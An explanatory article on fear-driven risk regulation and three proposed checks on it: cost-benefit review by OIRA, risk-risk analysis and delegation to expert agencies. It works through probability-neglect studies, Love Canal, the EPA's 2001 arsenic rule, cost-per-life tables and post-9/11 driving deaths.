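# Cost-benefit review and expert agencies as checks on fear-driven regulation

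## Why fear of small risks produces regulation, and the three proposed checks

Risk regulation is law that limits hazards such as pollution, unsafe food, industrial accidents and dangerous technologies. Much of it starts with public alarm, which does not reliably show which hazards deserve a law. When a danger is vivid, people tend to react to how bad the outcome would be and give little weight to how likely it is. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, named this habit "probability neglect" in *Probability Neglect* (2002).

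Legal scholars have proposed three procedures to keep fear of small risks from turning directly into law. A central office can test whether a rule's benefits justify its costs, analysts can count the new dangers a precaution creates, and a legislature can leave the judgment to an agency of specialists. Critics answer that these procedures understate or omit rare catastrophes, which may be the harms that most need regulation. The dispute developed around chemicals, nuclear power and terrorism, and now extends to artificial intelligence.

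### How little the odds can matter

Economists judge reactions to risk against expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $20 is an expected loss of 20 cents, and a 99% chance is an expected loss of $19.80. Most people dislike risk and would pay somewhat more than these sums to avoid the gamble. But the amount they pay should rise steeply as the loss goes from improbable to nearly certain.

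In a 2001 study, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment that carried some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". They asked others about a chance of a $20 penalty instead. Sunstein reports that the median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For the penalty, the median payments were $1 and $18. A 99-fold rise in probability therefore increased the median payment by less than half for the shock, but 18-fold for the penalty.

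Sunstein then tested the idea on a hazard that regulators handle. Eighty-three law students at the University of Chicago stated the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, choosing among seven sums from $0 to "$800 or more". Sunstein randomly divided them into four groups, varying whether the risk was 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000 and whether the question mentioned cancer plainly or called it "very gruesome and intensely painful". If emotion makes people neglect probability, the tenfold difference in risk should change the answers less among students who read the gruesome description. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report the same survey with 67 students at Harvard Law School.

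| Survey and description of the cancer | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000: mean payment (median) | Risk of 1 in 100,000: mean payment (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 ($25) | $194 ($100) |
| Chicago, gruesome | $133 ($100) | $241 ($100) |
| Harvard, plain | $59 ($25) | $241 ($100) |
| Harvard, gruesome | $211 ($200) | $250 ($100) |

Both surveys' results lean in the direction Sunstein predicted, but neither is firm. At Chicago, the mean payment rose by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. At Harvard, it roughly quadrupled in the plain groups and barely changed in the gruesome ones. The difference between the two Chicago increases, which tests the hypothesis, was not statistically significant, and the Harvard groups had between 13 and 20 people each. There is stronger evidence that the Chicago students, across both descriptions, would pay only about twice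 as much to remove ten times the risk.

This insensitivity occurs even without strong emotion. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, whose work Sunstein reviews, found that people would pay the same average premium to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. A small probability seen on its own means little to most people, who instead sort situations into safe and unsafe. Many people treat a risk below some threshold as zero and pay little or nothing to insure against it, but pay far more than the expected loss when a risk is above the threshold. Probability neglect therefore includes indifference as well as panic. One person may sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but if 200 million people face it, a regulator should expect 400 victims.

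Whether emotion worsens insensitivity to probability is harder to establish, and the better evidence comes from choices rather than stated prices. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked 40 students in Basel what they would pay to avoid each of twelve drug side effects, such as insomnia or memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, each with a stated chance of a side effect, and between pairs of money losses that matched their own valuations. For example, a student who would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever might face a 15% chance of fever in one task and a 15% chance of losing 20 francs in the other. Someone who weighed outcomes by their probability would make the same choice in both tasks, but these students reversed their choice 46% of the time. They picked the option with the better expected value in 49% of the drug problems, about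 the rate expected by chance, and in 61% of the money problems. A later experiment in the paper tracked which information people looked up and found that they paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were medical.

Philips, Pachur and colleagues, in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, call the affect gap robust. In their study of 153 students in Belgium, telling students to answer as fast as possible did not widen the gap. This counts against the idea that emotion merely uses up the attention people need to weigh the odds.

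Emotion may not be the cause, though. In *Valuing Money and Things* (2010), McGraw, Shafir and Todorov offer a simpler explanation, which is that people can combine a percentage with a sum of money more easily than with a fever, so they respond less to probability when the outcome is something other than money. An experiment with real pain is consistent with this doubt about emotion. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), Berns, Capra and colleagues had 37 volunteers choose between options such as a one-in-six chance of a strong shock and a one-in-three chance of a milder one, and then delivered the shocks. In the formula they fitted, a value of 1 means people take probabilities at face value, and lower values mean they give small probabilities too much weight. The median volunteer's value was 0.685, almost exactly the figure from earlier studies of imagined money losses. At that value, people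 treat a one-in-six chance (about 17%) as if it were about 23%, which is a distortion but hardly neglect. However, the experiment tested no probability below one in six, so the result may not apply to risks of one in a million.

One of the 2001 paper's experiments has also failed to replicate. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists a single failed attempt, from 2018. It repeated a companion experiment, not the shock study. In the original, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star; 70% preferred the kiss when the prize was only 1% likely and 35% when it was certain. Among 7,218 new participants, 47% preferred the kiss when the prize was 1% likely and 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. Zeckhauser and Sunstein, however, report a revised shock experiment in which people offered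 about as much to remove a 1% chance of a shock as to remove a certain one. Even so, the contrast between $7 and $10 is weak evidence on its own. The general insensitivity to small probabilities has much better support than the claim that fear causes it.

Some of these answers may not be mistakes. People may have a considered dislike of dangers that others impose on them, that they cannot control, or that fall mainly on the poor, and they may express that dislike by paying an amount that does not depend on the odds. Sunstein accepts that such concerns are real but thinks probability neglect explains much of the disagreement between the public and experts over nuclear power, terrorism and shark attacks.

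### How private fear becomes a law

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how one person's misjudgment of a risk can spread until it produces a statute. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. This differs from probability neglect, in which a person leaves probability out of the decision instead of overestimating it. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, and both lead people to give small risks too much weight.

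Most people cannot investigate a hazard themselves, so they base their beliefs on what others appear to believe. Each person who adopts a belief makes it look better founded to the next, which economists call an informational cascade. In a reputational cascade, people who have doubts keep quiet or voice the common view because they would lose approval by dissenting. Both processes fill public discussion with examples of the danger. As the examples come to mind more easily, the danger seems more likely and more people speak up. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, which can happen without anyone being foolish or dishonest. They use the term availability entrepreneurs for the activists, journalists, officials or companies that deliberately start one.

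Their most detailed example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were later built there. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and the local newspaper began to print residents' accounts of black sludge and children with burns. Government tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the finding in early 1978 but judged the water safe to drink.

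Lois Gibbs, a resident who read the newspaper stories that June, took a petition door to door and became president of the homeowners' association. The local health department responded by giving residents tables of test results they couldn't interpret. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and urged pregnant women and children under two to leave. The families who were to stay reasonably asked why the place was safe for them. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed within two weeks to move 239 families at the state's expense. President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency.

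Scientists who re-examined the evidence soon suggested that officials had overstated the danger, but by then activists and residents treated sceptics as parties to a cover-up. In early 1980 someone leaked a study reporting chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents before the EPA could have it reviewed, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Other scientists later rejected the study as flawed. A panel that Carey had appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this had no visible influence on events. In May residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Polls that year found that 80% of Americans favoured prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Congress passed the Superfund law, with $1.6 billion for clean-up over five years, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion.

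Kuran and Sunstein reviewed the health studies available in 1999 and concluded that no one had shown that the site posed a significant risk to anyone. They contrasted the money spent on waste dumps with the roughly 400,000 Americans who died each year from tobacco. Their account has limits, some of which they state themselves. The EPA had begun drafting a law on waste sites before the 1978 headlines, so the cascade sped up the law and increased support for it but did not create the idea. Cascades can also do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. Kuran and Sunstein chose their cases to illustrate the mechanism, so the cases do not show how often public alarm leads to bad laws rather than good ones.

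Trying to correct the public's beliefs is unlikely to help. In studies that Sunstein cites, people who discussed a low-probability risk grew more worried even when most of the discussion consisted of credible assurances that the chance of harm was tiny, because talking about the danger made it easier to picture. This is one reason reformers stopped relying on reassurance and looked for procedures that would account for the probability of harm when the public had ignored it.

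### Review by a cost-benefit office

In the United States the main check of this kind is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of the White House budget office that reviews federal agencies' significant draft rules. Congress created it in 1980, chiefly to control government paperwork. President Ronald Reagan greatly expanded its role in February 1981 with Executive Order 12291, which barred agencies, so far as the law allowed, from regulating unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. Agencies also had to send the budget office an analysis of every major rule. President Bill Clinton replaced this order in September 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which kept central review but confined it to significant rules, set deadlines and required more disclosure. It also softened the test by requiring that benefits "justify" costs and that agencies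 consider effects they cannot quantify.

An agency first tells OIRA which rules it is planning and which of those it considers significant. A rule is significant if it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, interfere with another agency's work, alter federal benefit programmes or raise novel legal or policy questions. The agency then submits the draft with an assessment of its costs and benefits. If the rule meets the $100 million threshold, the agency must also quantify them where feasible and compare the main alternatives. OIRA's staff examine the analysis, collect comments from other departments and negotiate changes, normally within 90 days. They may clear the draft or return it with written reasons, and the agency may withdraw it. After clearance, the agency publishes the proposal, takes public comments, revises the text and sends the final version through the same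 review. If the agency and OIRA cannot agree, the president decides, or the vice president does so on the president's behalf. The 1993 order exempted independent commissions such as the Securities and Exchange Commission from this review, but an order of February 2025 extended it to them.

The review centres on a cost-benefit analysis, which estimates a rule's good and bad effects, in money where possible. The budget office's instructions for it are called Circular A-4. The analysis helps check fear because the analyst must estimate how many deaths or injuries the rule would prevent, which depends on how likely the harm is, and can't just describe the worst case. OIRA reviews the rules that agencies write, not acts of Congress, so it could not have stopped the Superfund law itself.

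Analysts compare prevented deaths with costs by using the value of a statistical life, which is the price of small reductions in risk added up over many people, not the price of any particular person's life. Suppose each of 100,000 workers accepts an extra $100 a year for a job that adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of death. One extra death is expected among them each year, and together they receive $10 million for bearing the risk, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. If analysts took such values from frightened people, they would bring probability neglect into the analysis, as the arsenic surveys show. A median payment of $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 implies $10 million for each expected cancer. The same $100 for a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, which is what the Chicago students offered after the gruesome description, implies $100 million.

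A rule's costs often come now and its benefits decades later, so analysts also apply a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce future amounts to compare them with present ones. They do this partly because money invested today would grow in the meantime. A benefit worth $1 million in 50 years counts as about $228,000 today at a 3% rate and about $34,000 at 7%. The choice of rate can therefore determine whether a rule against a slow or distant harm passes a cost-benefit test.

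### Risk-risk analysis

A precaution can itself cause harm. Risk-risk analysis compares the danger that a rule reduces with the dangers it creates or increases, which scholars call countervailing risks. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of TWA flight 800, which crashed in 1996 and killed all 230 people on board. None of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile, yet within 45 days a White House commission proposed new measures against terrorism, at a direct cost to taxpayers of about $400 million a year. Because the measures made flying slower and more expensive, some travellers would drive instead, which is far more dangerous. The measures may therefore have caused more deaths than they prevented. The strength of this argument depends on an estimate of how many people switch from flying to driving. Fear fixes attention on one danger at a time, and risk-risk analysis acts as a check by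 also counting the dangers people overlook.

### Delegation to an expert agency

An expert agency is a government body staffed by specialists, such as the EPA or the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with statutory power to assess or regulate a class of hazards. The case for delegating to these agencies follows from Sunstein's account of how experts think: they look mainly at the number of lives at stake, so they routinely consider probability. Sunstein adds that experts have their own biases and are often wrong. Good risk estimates also do not protect an agency from a cascade. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000. By then shops had cleared their shelves of apples, and the agency then announced that it would seek legal changes to make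 suspected carcinogens easier to ban. Kuran and Sunstein therefore propose, among other things, better insulating civil servants from mass demands for new rules.

### The objection from catastrophe

All three checks work best when someone can supply a probability, and the main objection to them is that for some disasters nobody can do so reliably. Take a disaster that would kill ten million people. If its chance is one in a million each year, the expected loss is ten deaths a year, or $100 million at $10 million per statistical life. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. Records narrow such a range for car crashes or a common pollutant, but there are none for a disaster that has never happened. An analyst who cannot defend either figure may leave the benefit of preventing the disaster out of the total, which treats it as zero. Even if the benefit is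 included, discounting shrinks it when the disaster lies far in the future. Risk-risk analysis can also underweight catastrophes, because the side effects of a precaution are often familiar and easier to count. Specialists trained on frequent accidents may have no method for assessing a disaster without precedent. Public fear does not reliably compensate, since people tend to neglect disasters that nobody has yet experienced. Defenders can answer that an analysis may report a range or describe the benefit in words, and that the 1993 order tells agencies to consider what they cannot quantify. Critics doubt that a written description will carry as much weight as dollar figures.

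## Calculating whether a feared hazard justifies a rule

How much weight a dollar figure deserves depends on how analysts calculate it. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, they ask what would happen without the rule, what other rules are possible, how likely and how bad the harm is, and how much of it each rule would prevent. They then put a money value on the prevented harm, subtract the costs, and test how much the result depends on their assumptions. The US limit on arsenic in drinking water is a good example because the EPA published its figures in detail and other analysts reworked them.

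Large doses of arsenic are poisonous, and smaller doses over many years can cause cancer, which was the subject of the argument in 2001. In January, as Bill Clinton was leaving office, the EPA cut the legal limit from 50 micrograms per litre (µg/L) to 10. George W. Bush's administration suspended the rule two months later, prompting public outrage. In a national poll that April, 56% of Americans opposed the suspension and 34% approved of it. In July the House of Representatives voted to restore the limit on the grounds that arsenic "is a poison". *The Arithmetic of Arsenic* (Sunstein, 2001) traces the outcry to "intuitive toxicology". This includes the belief that any substance that causes cancer is unsafe and that governments should ban it, which gives people no reason to ask how much arsenic is in the water.

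### The steps, applied to arsenic

Analysts start from a baseline, the world without the new rule. For the arsenic rule, the baseline was the old limit of 50 µg/L, under which most water already contained far less arsenic than the law allowed. The EPA estimated in *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001) that only about 3,433 of the 74,000 water systems under the rule would need new treatment. With a baseline, analysts can go beyond the alarming fact that water contains arsenic and estimate how much it contains and who drinks it.

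The next step is to list alternatives. Alarmed people tend to consider only removing the substance or doing nothing. The EPA's health goal for arsenic was zero, but it judged that 3 µg/L was the lowest limit water systems could feasibly meet, and it compared that limit with 5, 10 and 20 µg/L. The law generally required the agency to set the limit as close to the goal as feasible, but a 1996 amendment let it choose a weaker limit if the benefits of the feasible one would not justify the costs.

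Estimating the size and probability of the harm corrects probability neglect more directly than any other step, but it was also the weakest step in the analysis of arsenic. No study of people drinking water at or below the old limit was large enough to show whether they had more cancer. The EPA therefore used data from rural Taiwan, where people had drunk water containing much more arsenic. It adjusted for the arsenic in Taiwanese food and cooking water, then assumed that risk falls in a straight line as the dose falls.

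A rule's benefit is only the harm it prevents, but people who fear a hazard may assume the rule removes all of it. Even the strictest feasible limit on arsenic in drinking water would leave some in the water. The EPA estimated that a limit of 10 µg/L would prevent 37 to 56 cases of bladder and lung cancer a year, 21 to 30 of them fatal, and that a limit of 3 µg/L would prevent 57 to 138 cases.

To put a dollar value on these cases, the EPA used $6.1 million as the value of a statistical life. It had no figure for non-fatal cancer, so it used $607,000, an estimate of what people would pay to avoid chronic bronchitis. At the low end, 21.3 deaths come to about $130 million and 16.1 non-fatal cases to about $10 million, or $140 million a year in total. The high end is $198 million a year. The calculation does not account for how gruesome the disease is. This removes one source of exaggeration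 but may also omit something people reasonably care about. The EPA cited a 1999 study suggesting that dread of cancer could double the value of preventing a death from it.

People who demand protection from a hazard seldom say what it would cost. The EPA estimated that the 10 µg/L limit would cost $180 million a year with equipment costs spread over time at a 3% discount rate, and $206 million at 7%. Households in the affected systems would pay an average of $32 a year, ranging from less than $1 in the largest systems to $327 in systems serving fewer than 100 people, where few customers share the cost of a treatment plant.

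Net benefits are the benefits minus the costs. The table gives the EPA's yearly estimates in 1999 dollars, with costs at the 3% rate.

| Limit | Deaths prevented | Benefits ($ million) | Costs ($ million) | Net benefits ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 µg/L | 33 to 74 | 214 to 491 | 698 | −484 to −207 |
| 5 µg/L | 29 to 54 | 191 to 356 | 415 | −224 to −59 |
| 10 µg/L | 21 to 30 | 140 to 198 | 180 | −41 to +17 |
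| 20 µg/L | 10 to 11 | 66 to 75 | 67 | −1 to +9 |

These totals do not show the added cost and benefit of each further cut in arsenic. Lowering the limit from 20 to 10 µg/L adds $114 million in costs and between $73 million and $122 million in benefits, so the added benefits may or may not exceed the added costs. Lowering it from 5 to 3 adds $283 million in costs and at most $135 million in benefits. Below 10 µg/L, each further reduction costs more per cancer prevented than the one before, though people who want a hazard gone may want every reduction as much as the first.

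The EPA chose 10 µg/L even though the costs exceeded the benefits it had counted over most of the range. It argued that the law required benefits to "justify" costs, not to equal them in dollars. It also pointed to effects it had not been able to quantify, including heart disease and cancers of the skin, kidney and liver. By a simple break-even calculation, those effects would have had to be worth about seven more prevented deaths a year to close the gap at the low end of the range. But they also favour a limit of 5 µg/L, which the agency argued against mainly on the basis of the effects it had counted.

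Finally, analysts run a sensitivity test, changing the doubtful assumptions to see whether the answer changes. The EPA's main estimate valued the prevented cancers as if they would all have occurred immediately, although cancer usually appears years after exposure. When the agency assumed a 20-year delay and made a small adjustment for rising incomes, the value of the prevented deaths fell from $130–182 million to $73–103 million at a 3% discount rate and to $34–48 million at 7%. The EPA's science advisers had recommended allowing for the delay in the main estimate, but the agency kept it in a separate test because nobody knew how long the delay was.

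### How far the answer moves

Jason Burnett and Robert Hahn, researchers at a joint centre of two Washington think tanks, published a rival analysis, *A Costly Benefit*, in the magazine *Regulation* (2001). They accepted the EPA's cost estimate, rounded to $210 million a year, and changed only the assumptions behind the benefits.

| Assumptions | Lives saved a year | Benefits ($ million) | Cost per life saved ($ million) |
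|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's model | 28 | 170 | 7.5 |
| EPA's model with a 20-year delay | 28 | 50 | 26 |
| Burnett and Hahn's high estimate | 110 | 200 | 6.4 |
| Burnett and Hahn's best estimate | 11 | 20 | 65 |
| Burnett and Hahn's low estimate | 5.5 | 10 | 130 |

Their best estimate starts from the EPA's figure of 28 lives. They doubled that figure to allow for cancers the agency had not counted, then divided it by five because the body can process about 80% of the arsenic it takes in at low doses, which left about 11 lives. They valued each at $1.8 million instead of $6.1 million, mostly because they assumed a 20-year delay and discounted at 7%. The costs exceed the benefits in every row, though by only about $10 million in the high estimate.

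Several of these choices have little support. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had suggested that arsenic might cause up to eight times as many cancers overall as bladder cancers. Burnett and Hahn halved this to four because the EPA had already counted two kinds of cancer, and then chose two as a reasonable value between one and four. Sunstein respects their work but thinks this number "seems arbitrary", as the legal scholar Amy Sinden points out in *Cost-Benefit Lite* (2004), her critique of his case for cost-benefit analysis. Burnett and Hahn concede that they had no strong basis for some of their numbers and say that scientific experts were reluctant to supply better ones.

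Sunstein reworked the assumptions and found a wider range. The published summary of his article gives 0 to 112 lives saved a year and $0 to $560 million in benefits. The text of his August 2001 draft gives 5 to 112 lives and $10 million to $1.2 billion. According to Sinden, a later book by Sunstein gives $13 million to $3.4 billion. The summary and the draft have the same maximum number of lives, so their highest benefits must differ because of the dollar values used.

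The number of lives saved depends above all on what happens at low doses. If risk falls in proportion to the dose, small amounts of arsenic still cause some cancers, but if the body can cope with small amounts, they may cause almost none. According to a toxicology textbook that Sunstein quotes, models that fit the same evidence can differ 70,000-fold in the risk they predict at low doses, an uncertainty that more careful economics would not remove.

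### What the arsenic analysis settled

Although the estimates vary widely, they put a rough ceiling on the benefits of about 112 lives saved a year. Many people in the debate had spoken as if the government were letting poison flow from the tap. The ceiling is not firm, because Burnett and Hahn's similar figure of 110 allows for other cancers but not for heart disease. Still, legislators can use it to compare the arsenic rule with other ways of saving lives.

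The analysis also changed the rule. The EPA had proposed a limit of 5 µg/L in June 2000 and moved to 10 after revising its estimates of costs and cancer risk. Almost everyone who commented on the proposal agreed that the benefits of 3 µg/L did not justify its costs. The analysis could not show whether 10 was better than 20, or better than leaving the old limit in place. The EPA then had three expert panels reassess the science, the costs and the benefits, and announced on October 31, 2001, that it would keep the limit of 10.

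Sunstein concludes that there was no obviously right decision, but that the analysis showed why the decision was hard and where reasonable people could disagree. Sinden considers this a failure. Sunstein had defended cost-benefit analysis partly as a way to protect agencies from interest groups that exploit public fear. She argues that if reasonable assumptions can support almost any answer, each side will choose the assumptions that suit it and the agency will have more discretion. She also doubts that a reader of the EPA's published notice could have found the value judgments that Sunstein later identified.

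Her objection is strong against the claim that the numbers alone can determine the decision, but weaker against using analysis only as a check on fear. An official who knows that a rule will probably save between a handful and about a hundred lives a year still has a hard choice, but is much less likely to treat the hazard as either a mass poisoning or nothing at all. Arsenic was also easier to analyze than many hazards, because scientists could at least study people who had drunk heavily contaminated water.

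### Tables of cost per life saved

A single rule cannot show whether public fear misdirects regulation as a whole, so advocates of cost-benefit analysis usually point to tables that rank many rules by cost per life saved. John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, published an influential one in *A Review of the Record* (1986). He and his colleagues thought that data on past rules would help them judge new proposals. The table lists the risk before each rule, the lives the rule would save each year and the cost per life saved. A 1967 rule on car steering columns, for example, saved an estimated 1,300 lives a year at about $100,000 each in 1984 dollars. The White House budget office later reported that such figures from the 1970s and 1980s ranged from several hundred thousand dollars to billions of dollars per life.

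Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues built a much larger table in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). They collected published economic analyses of 587 measures, from vaccinations and fire prevention to limits on benzene, and adjusted the estimates to make them more comparable. They then divided each measure's net cost by the years of life it saved, so preventing a child's death counts for more than preventing an elderly person's. They found a median cost per year of life saved of $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

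In a second study, published in 1996, Tengs and Graham examined the 185 measures that had national data. They calculated that society could save 60,200 more people a year by spending the same money on the cheapest ways to save lives. Graham, who later ran OIRA, called the failure to do so "statistical murder". The results seem to be what probability neglect would produce, with large sums going to frightening chemicals and too little to ordinary accidents and illness.

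Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that many of the expensive measures existed only in the studies that estimated their costs. Nine of the ten costliest measures in the 1995 table were toxin controls, and no agency had put any of them into effect. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved, had never been proposed. Of the 90 environmental measures in the second study, the EPA had implemented 11. Many of the 90 were bans on asbestos products. The EPA had never banned ten of those products, and a court had overturned the bans on the other 21.

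This matters because nobody can move money away from a programme that spends none. Tengs replied that the study had assumed no implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures. For the rest, experts had estimated how widely each measure was in use, and some toxin controls might be in use without any rule requiring them. By Heinzerling's count, the study still treated at least 59 environmental rules as partly or fully in force when they had never been issued. She doubts that firms would voluntarily adopt measures that cost so much and mostly benefit other people. Tengs and Graham did not publish their implementation figures for individual measures or answer her requests for them. Without those figures, the estimate of 60,200 lives is poor evidence of waste in real regulation.

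The study also provides less evidence about environmental rules than its admirers suggest. More than half of the extra lives saved would come from wider use of medical measures, and less than 2% from rearranging the EPA's spending. Americans could be underusing cheap medical care even if regulators had made no mistakes about toxins.

Heinzerling also objects that the studies count only lives saved, so a rule gets no credit for preventing illness or protecting wildlife. This omission hurts the ranking of toxin controls more than that of seat belts, because a chemical may cause several diseases that take years to appear, while most of a seat belt's benefits show up in crash records. The EPA's arsenic analysis had a smaller gap of the same kind, since it quantified only two diseases.

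Heinzerling's 1998 article *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* had also criticised Morrall's table for discounting future lives in the same way as future money. In Burnett and Hahn's figures, assuming a 20-year delay and discounting at 7% raised the cost of the arsenic rule from $7.5 million to $26 million per life, although the rule prevented the same 28 deaths. Defenders of discounting can reply that most people would rather develop a fatal disease in 20 years than now. Sinden accepts that this preference may justify some discount within a person's own lifetime, but it does not determine the rate. Because discounting lives makes rules against cancer look worse than rules against accidents, readers of such a table need to know how much of the difference comes from the rate.

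Still, the cost of saving a life varies greatly. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, in a review of the field, blames restrictive statutes for rules with an "inordinately high cost per life saved". The EPA's arsenic figures also vary widely, even though they don't discount lives or compare different hazards. Cutting the limit from 50 to 20 µg/L would cost between $6 million and $7 million for each death prevented, while cutting it from 5 to 3 would cost between $14 million and $81 million. But the EPA rejected the expensive cuts. A table that listed all four options as "regulations" would make the agency look wasteful for considering limits it never imposed.

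### Signs of a bad analysis

A reader who cannot redo the calculations can still look for warning signs, such as important benefits listed without numbers. Sometimes there is no evidence to support a number, but sometimes the analysts have not tried hard enough to produce one. The EPA Science Advisory Board's 2001 review of the agency's work, *Arsenic Rule Benefits Analysis*, identified heart disease, diabetes, high blood pressure and skin cancer as effects that the agency could have quantified. Such gaps matter because people remember totals without their caveats. Frank Ackerman and Heinzerling, whom Sinden cites, observed that public discussion of the arsenic rule referred only to the EPA's numbers and ignored the illnesses the agency had been unable to count.

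A single precise figure should also raise suspicion. The EPA followed good practice in giving a range for the number of cancers and declining to name a best estimate. For the value of a statistical life, however, its main analysis used only $6.1 million, the average of more than two dozen studies whose results ran from $0.7 million to $16.3 million. Sinden thinks analysts have a standing incentive to narrow such ranges, because their job is to produce numbers that officials can compare.

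An agency that compares too few alternatives can miss a better rule. If the EPA had compared only its proposed limit of 5 µg/L with the old limit, its analysis would not have shown that a limit of 10 offered 56% to 73% of the benefits of the proposed limit for 43% of the cost. Burnett and Hahn complained that the agency had not looked carefully enough at limits between 10 and 50, or at treating only the water systems where treatment would do the most good. The law required one national standard, so the EPA could not have adopted the targeted approach, but analyzing it could have shown Congress what that requirement cost.

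It is harder to tell when officials have chosen a rule first and ordered the analysis afterwards. Two clues are that every doubtful assumption favours the same side, and that the preferred option stays the same however much the estimates change between the proposal and the final rule. The second clue is absent from the arsenic rule, because the EPA doubled its proposed limit after revising its estimates.

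## Counting the dangers a precaution creates

The EPA's arsenic figures compare lives saved with dollars spent, but a precaution can also cause deaths. An early essay on the problem, Chris Whipple's *Redistributing Risk*, discusses the pesticide EDB, whose leading substitutes had been studied less and might be no safer. Whipple also admitted that no one knew how common such cases were, and that many safety measures, perhaps most, do not obviously shift risk. An analyst therefore needs evidence for a risk created by a rule as much as for the danger that prompted it.

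### Four kinds of trade-off

John Graham, who had co-written the table of 587 life-saving measures, and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener turned such examples into a general method in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). The book's nine case studies range from oestrogen therapy and the licensing of elderly drivers to drinking water and pesticides (listed in Tumney's review, *Risk versus risk*). Graham and Wiener use "target risk" for the danger that regulators set out to reduce and "countervailing risks" for the new dangers that result. They sort countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The accompanying table gives their names for the four resulting types, with an example of each.

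| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: a pesticide's replacement causes the same cancer in the same consumers | Risk transfer: a taller chimney spares the neighbours but sends the smoke to a town downwind |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: chlorine kills germs in drinking water but forms by-products that may cause cancer | Risk transformation: consumers avoid a cancer risk, but the replacement pesticide poisons farm workers |

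The type of trade-off affects how hard the comparison is. With a risk offset, an analyst can count the cases on each side and subtract. When the dangers differ in kind, as infections and cancers do, the analyst must first convert them to a common unit, such as money or years of life. When the new danger falls on other people, even a correct subtraction doesn't settle whether the trade is fair. Farm workers, for example, may reasonably object to being poisoned for the sake of consumers.

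To find countervailing risks, an analyst first estimates how much of the target risk the measure would remove, then traces how people and firms would respond. They may turn to a substitute or give up something that protected them. Complying with the rule can also be dangerous. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite clean-ups under Superfund, the programme that followed Love Canal. A single site can take thousands of hours of labour with heavy earth-moving equipment, and workers face toxic chemicals and the ordinary risk of driving to work. The analyst then assesses each new danger by the same measures as the target risk: likelihood, severity, timing, number of people exposed and quality of evidence. Before accepting the trade-off, the analyst should look for an option that reduces both dangers, such as a third pesticide or better protective equipment.

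### Driving after September 2001

The argument about the security measures after flight 800 depended on how many travellers would drive instead of flying. Many Americans avoided flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so researchers could look for the consequences on the roads. In the best-known attempt, *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that Americans flew less, that some drove instead, and that some of those drivers died in crashes.

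Passengers flew 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17% fewer in November and 12% fewer in December. No one recorded how many people drove instead, so Gigerenzer looked for signs of the switch in traffic figures. If people had replaced flights with drives, driving should have jumped after the attacks, especially on the rural interstate highways that carry much long-distance traffic, and returned to normal as the fear faded. The table shows the change in miles driven compared with the same months a year earlier.

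| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

Most of these figures fit the idea that people replaced flights with long drives. But in the spring and summer of 2002, driving grew less on rural interstates than on roads in general, which is hard to explain if people were still making that switch.

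To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with that month's average for 1996 to 2000, when the numbers had been very stable. He raised this baseline by nine crashes a month because crashes in 2001 had been slightly above average before the attacks. Fatal crashes exceeded the baseline in every month from October 2001 to September 2002, by a total of 1,505. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that makes 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 people who died on the four hijacked planes.

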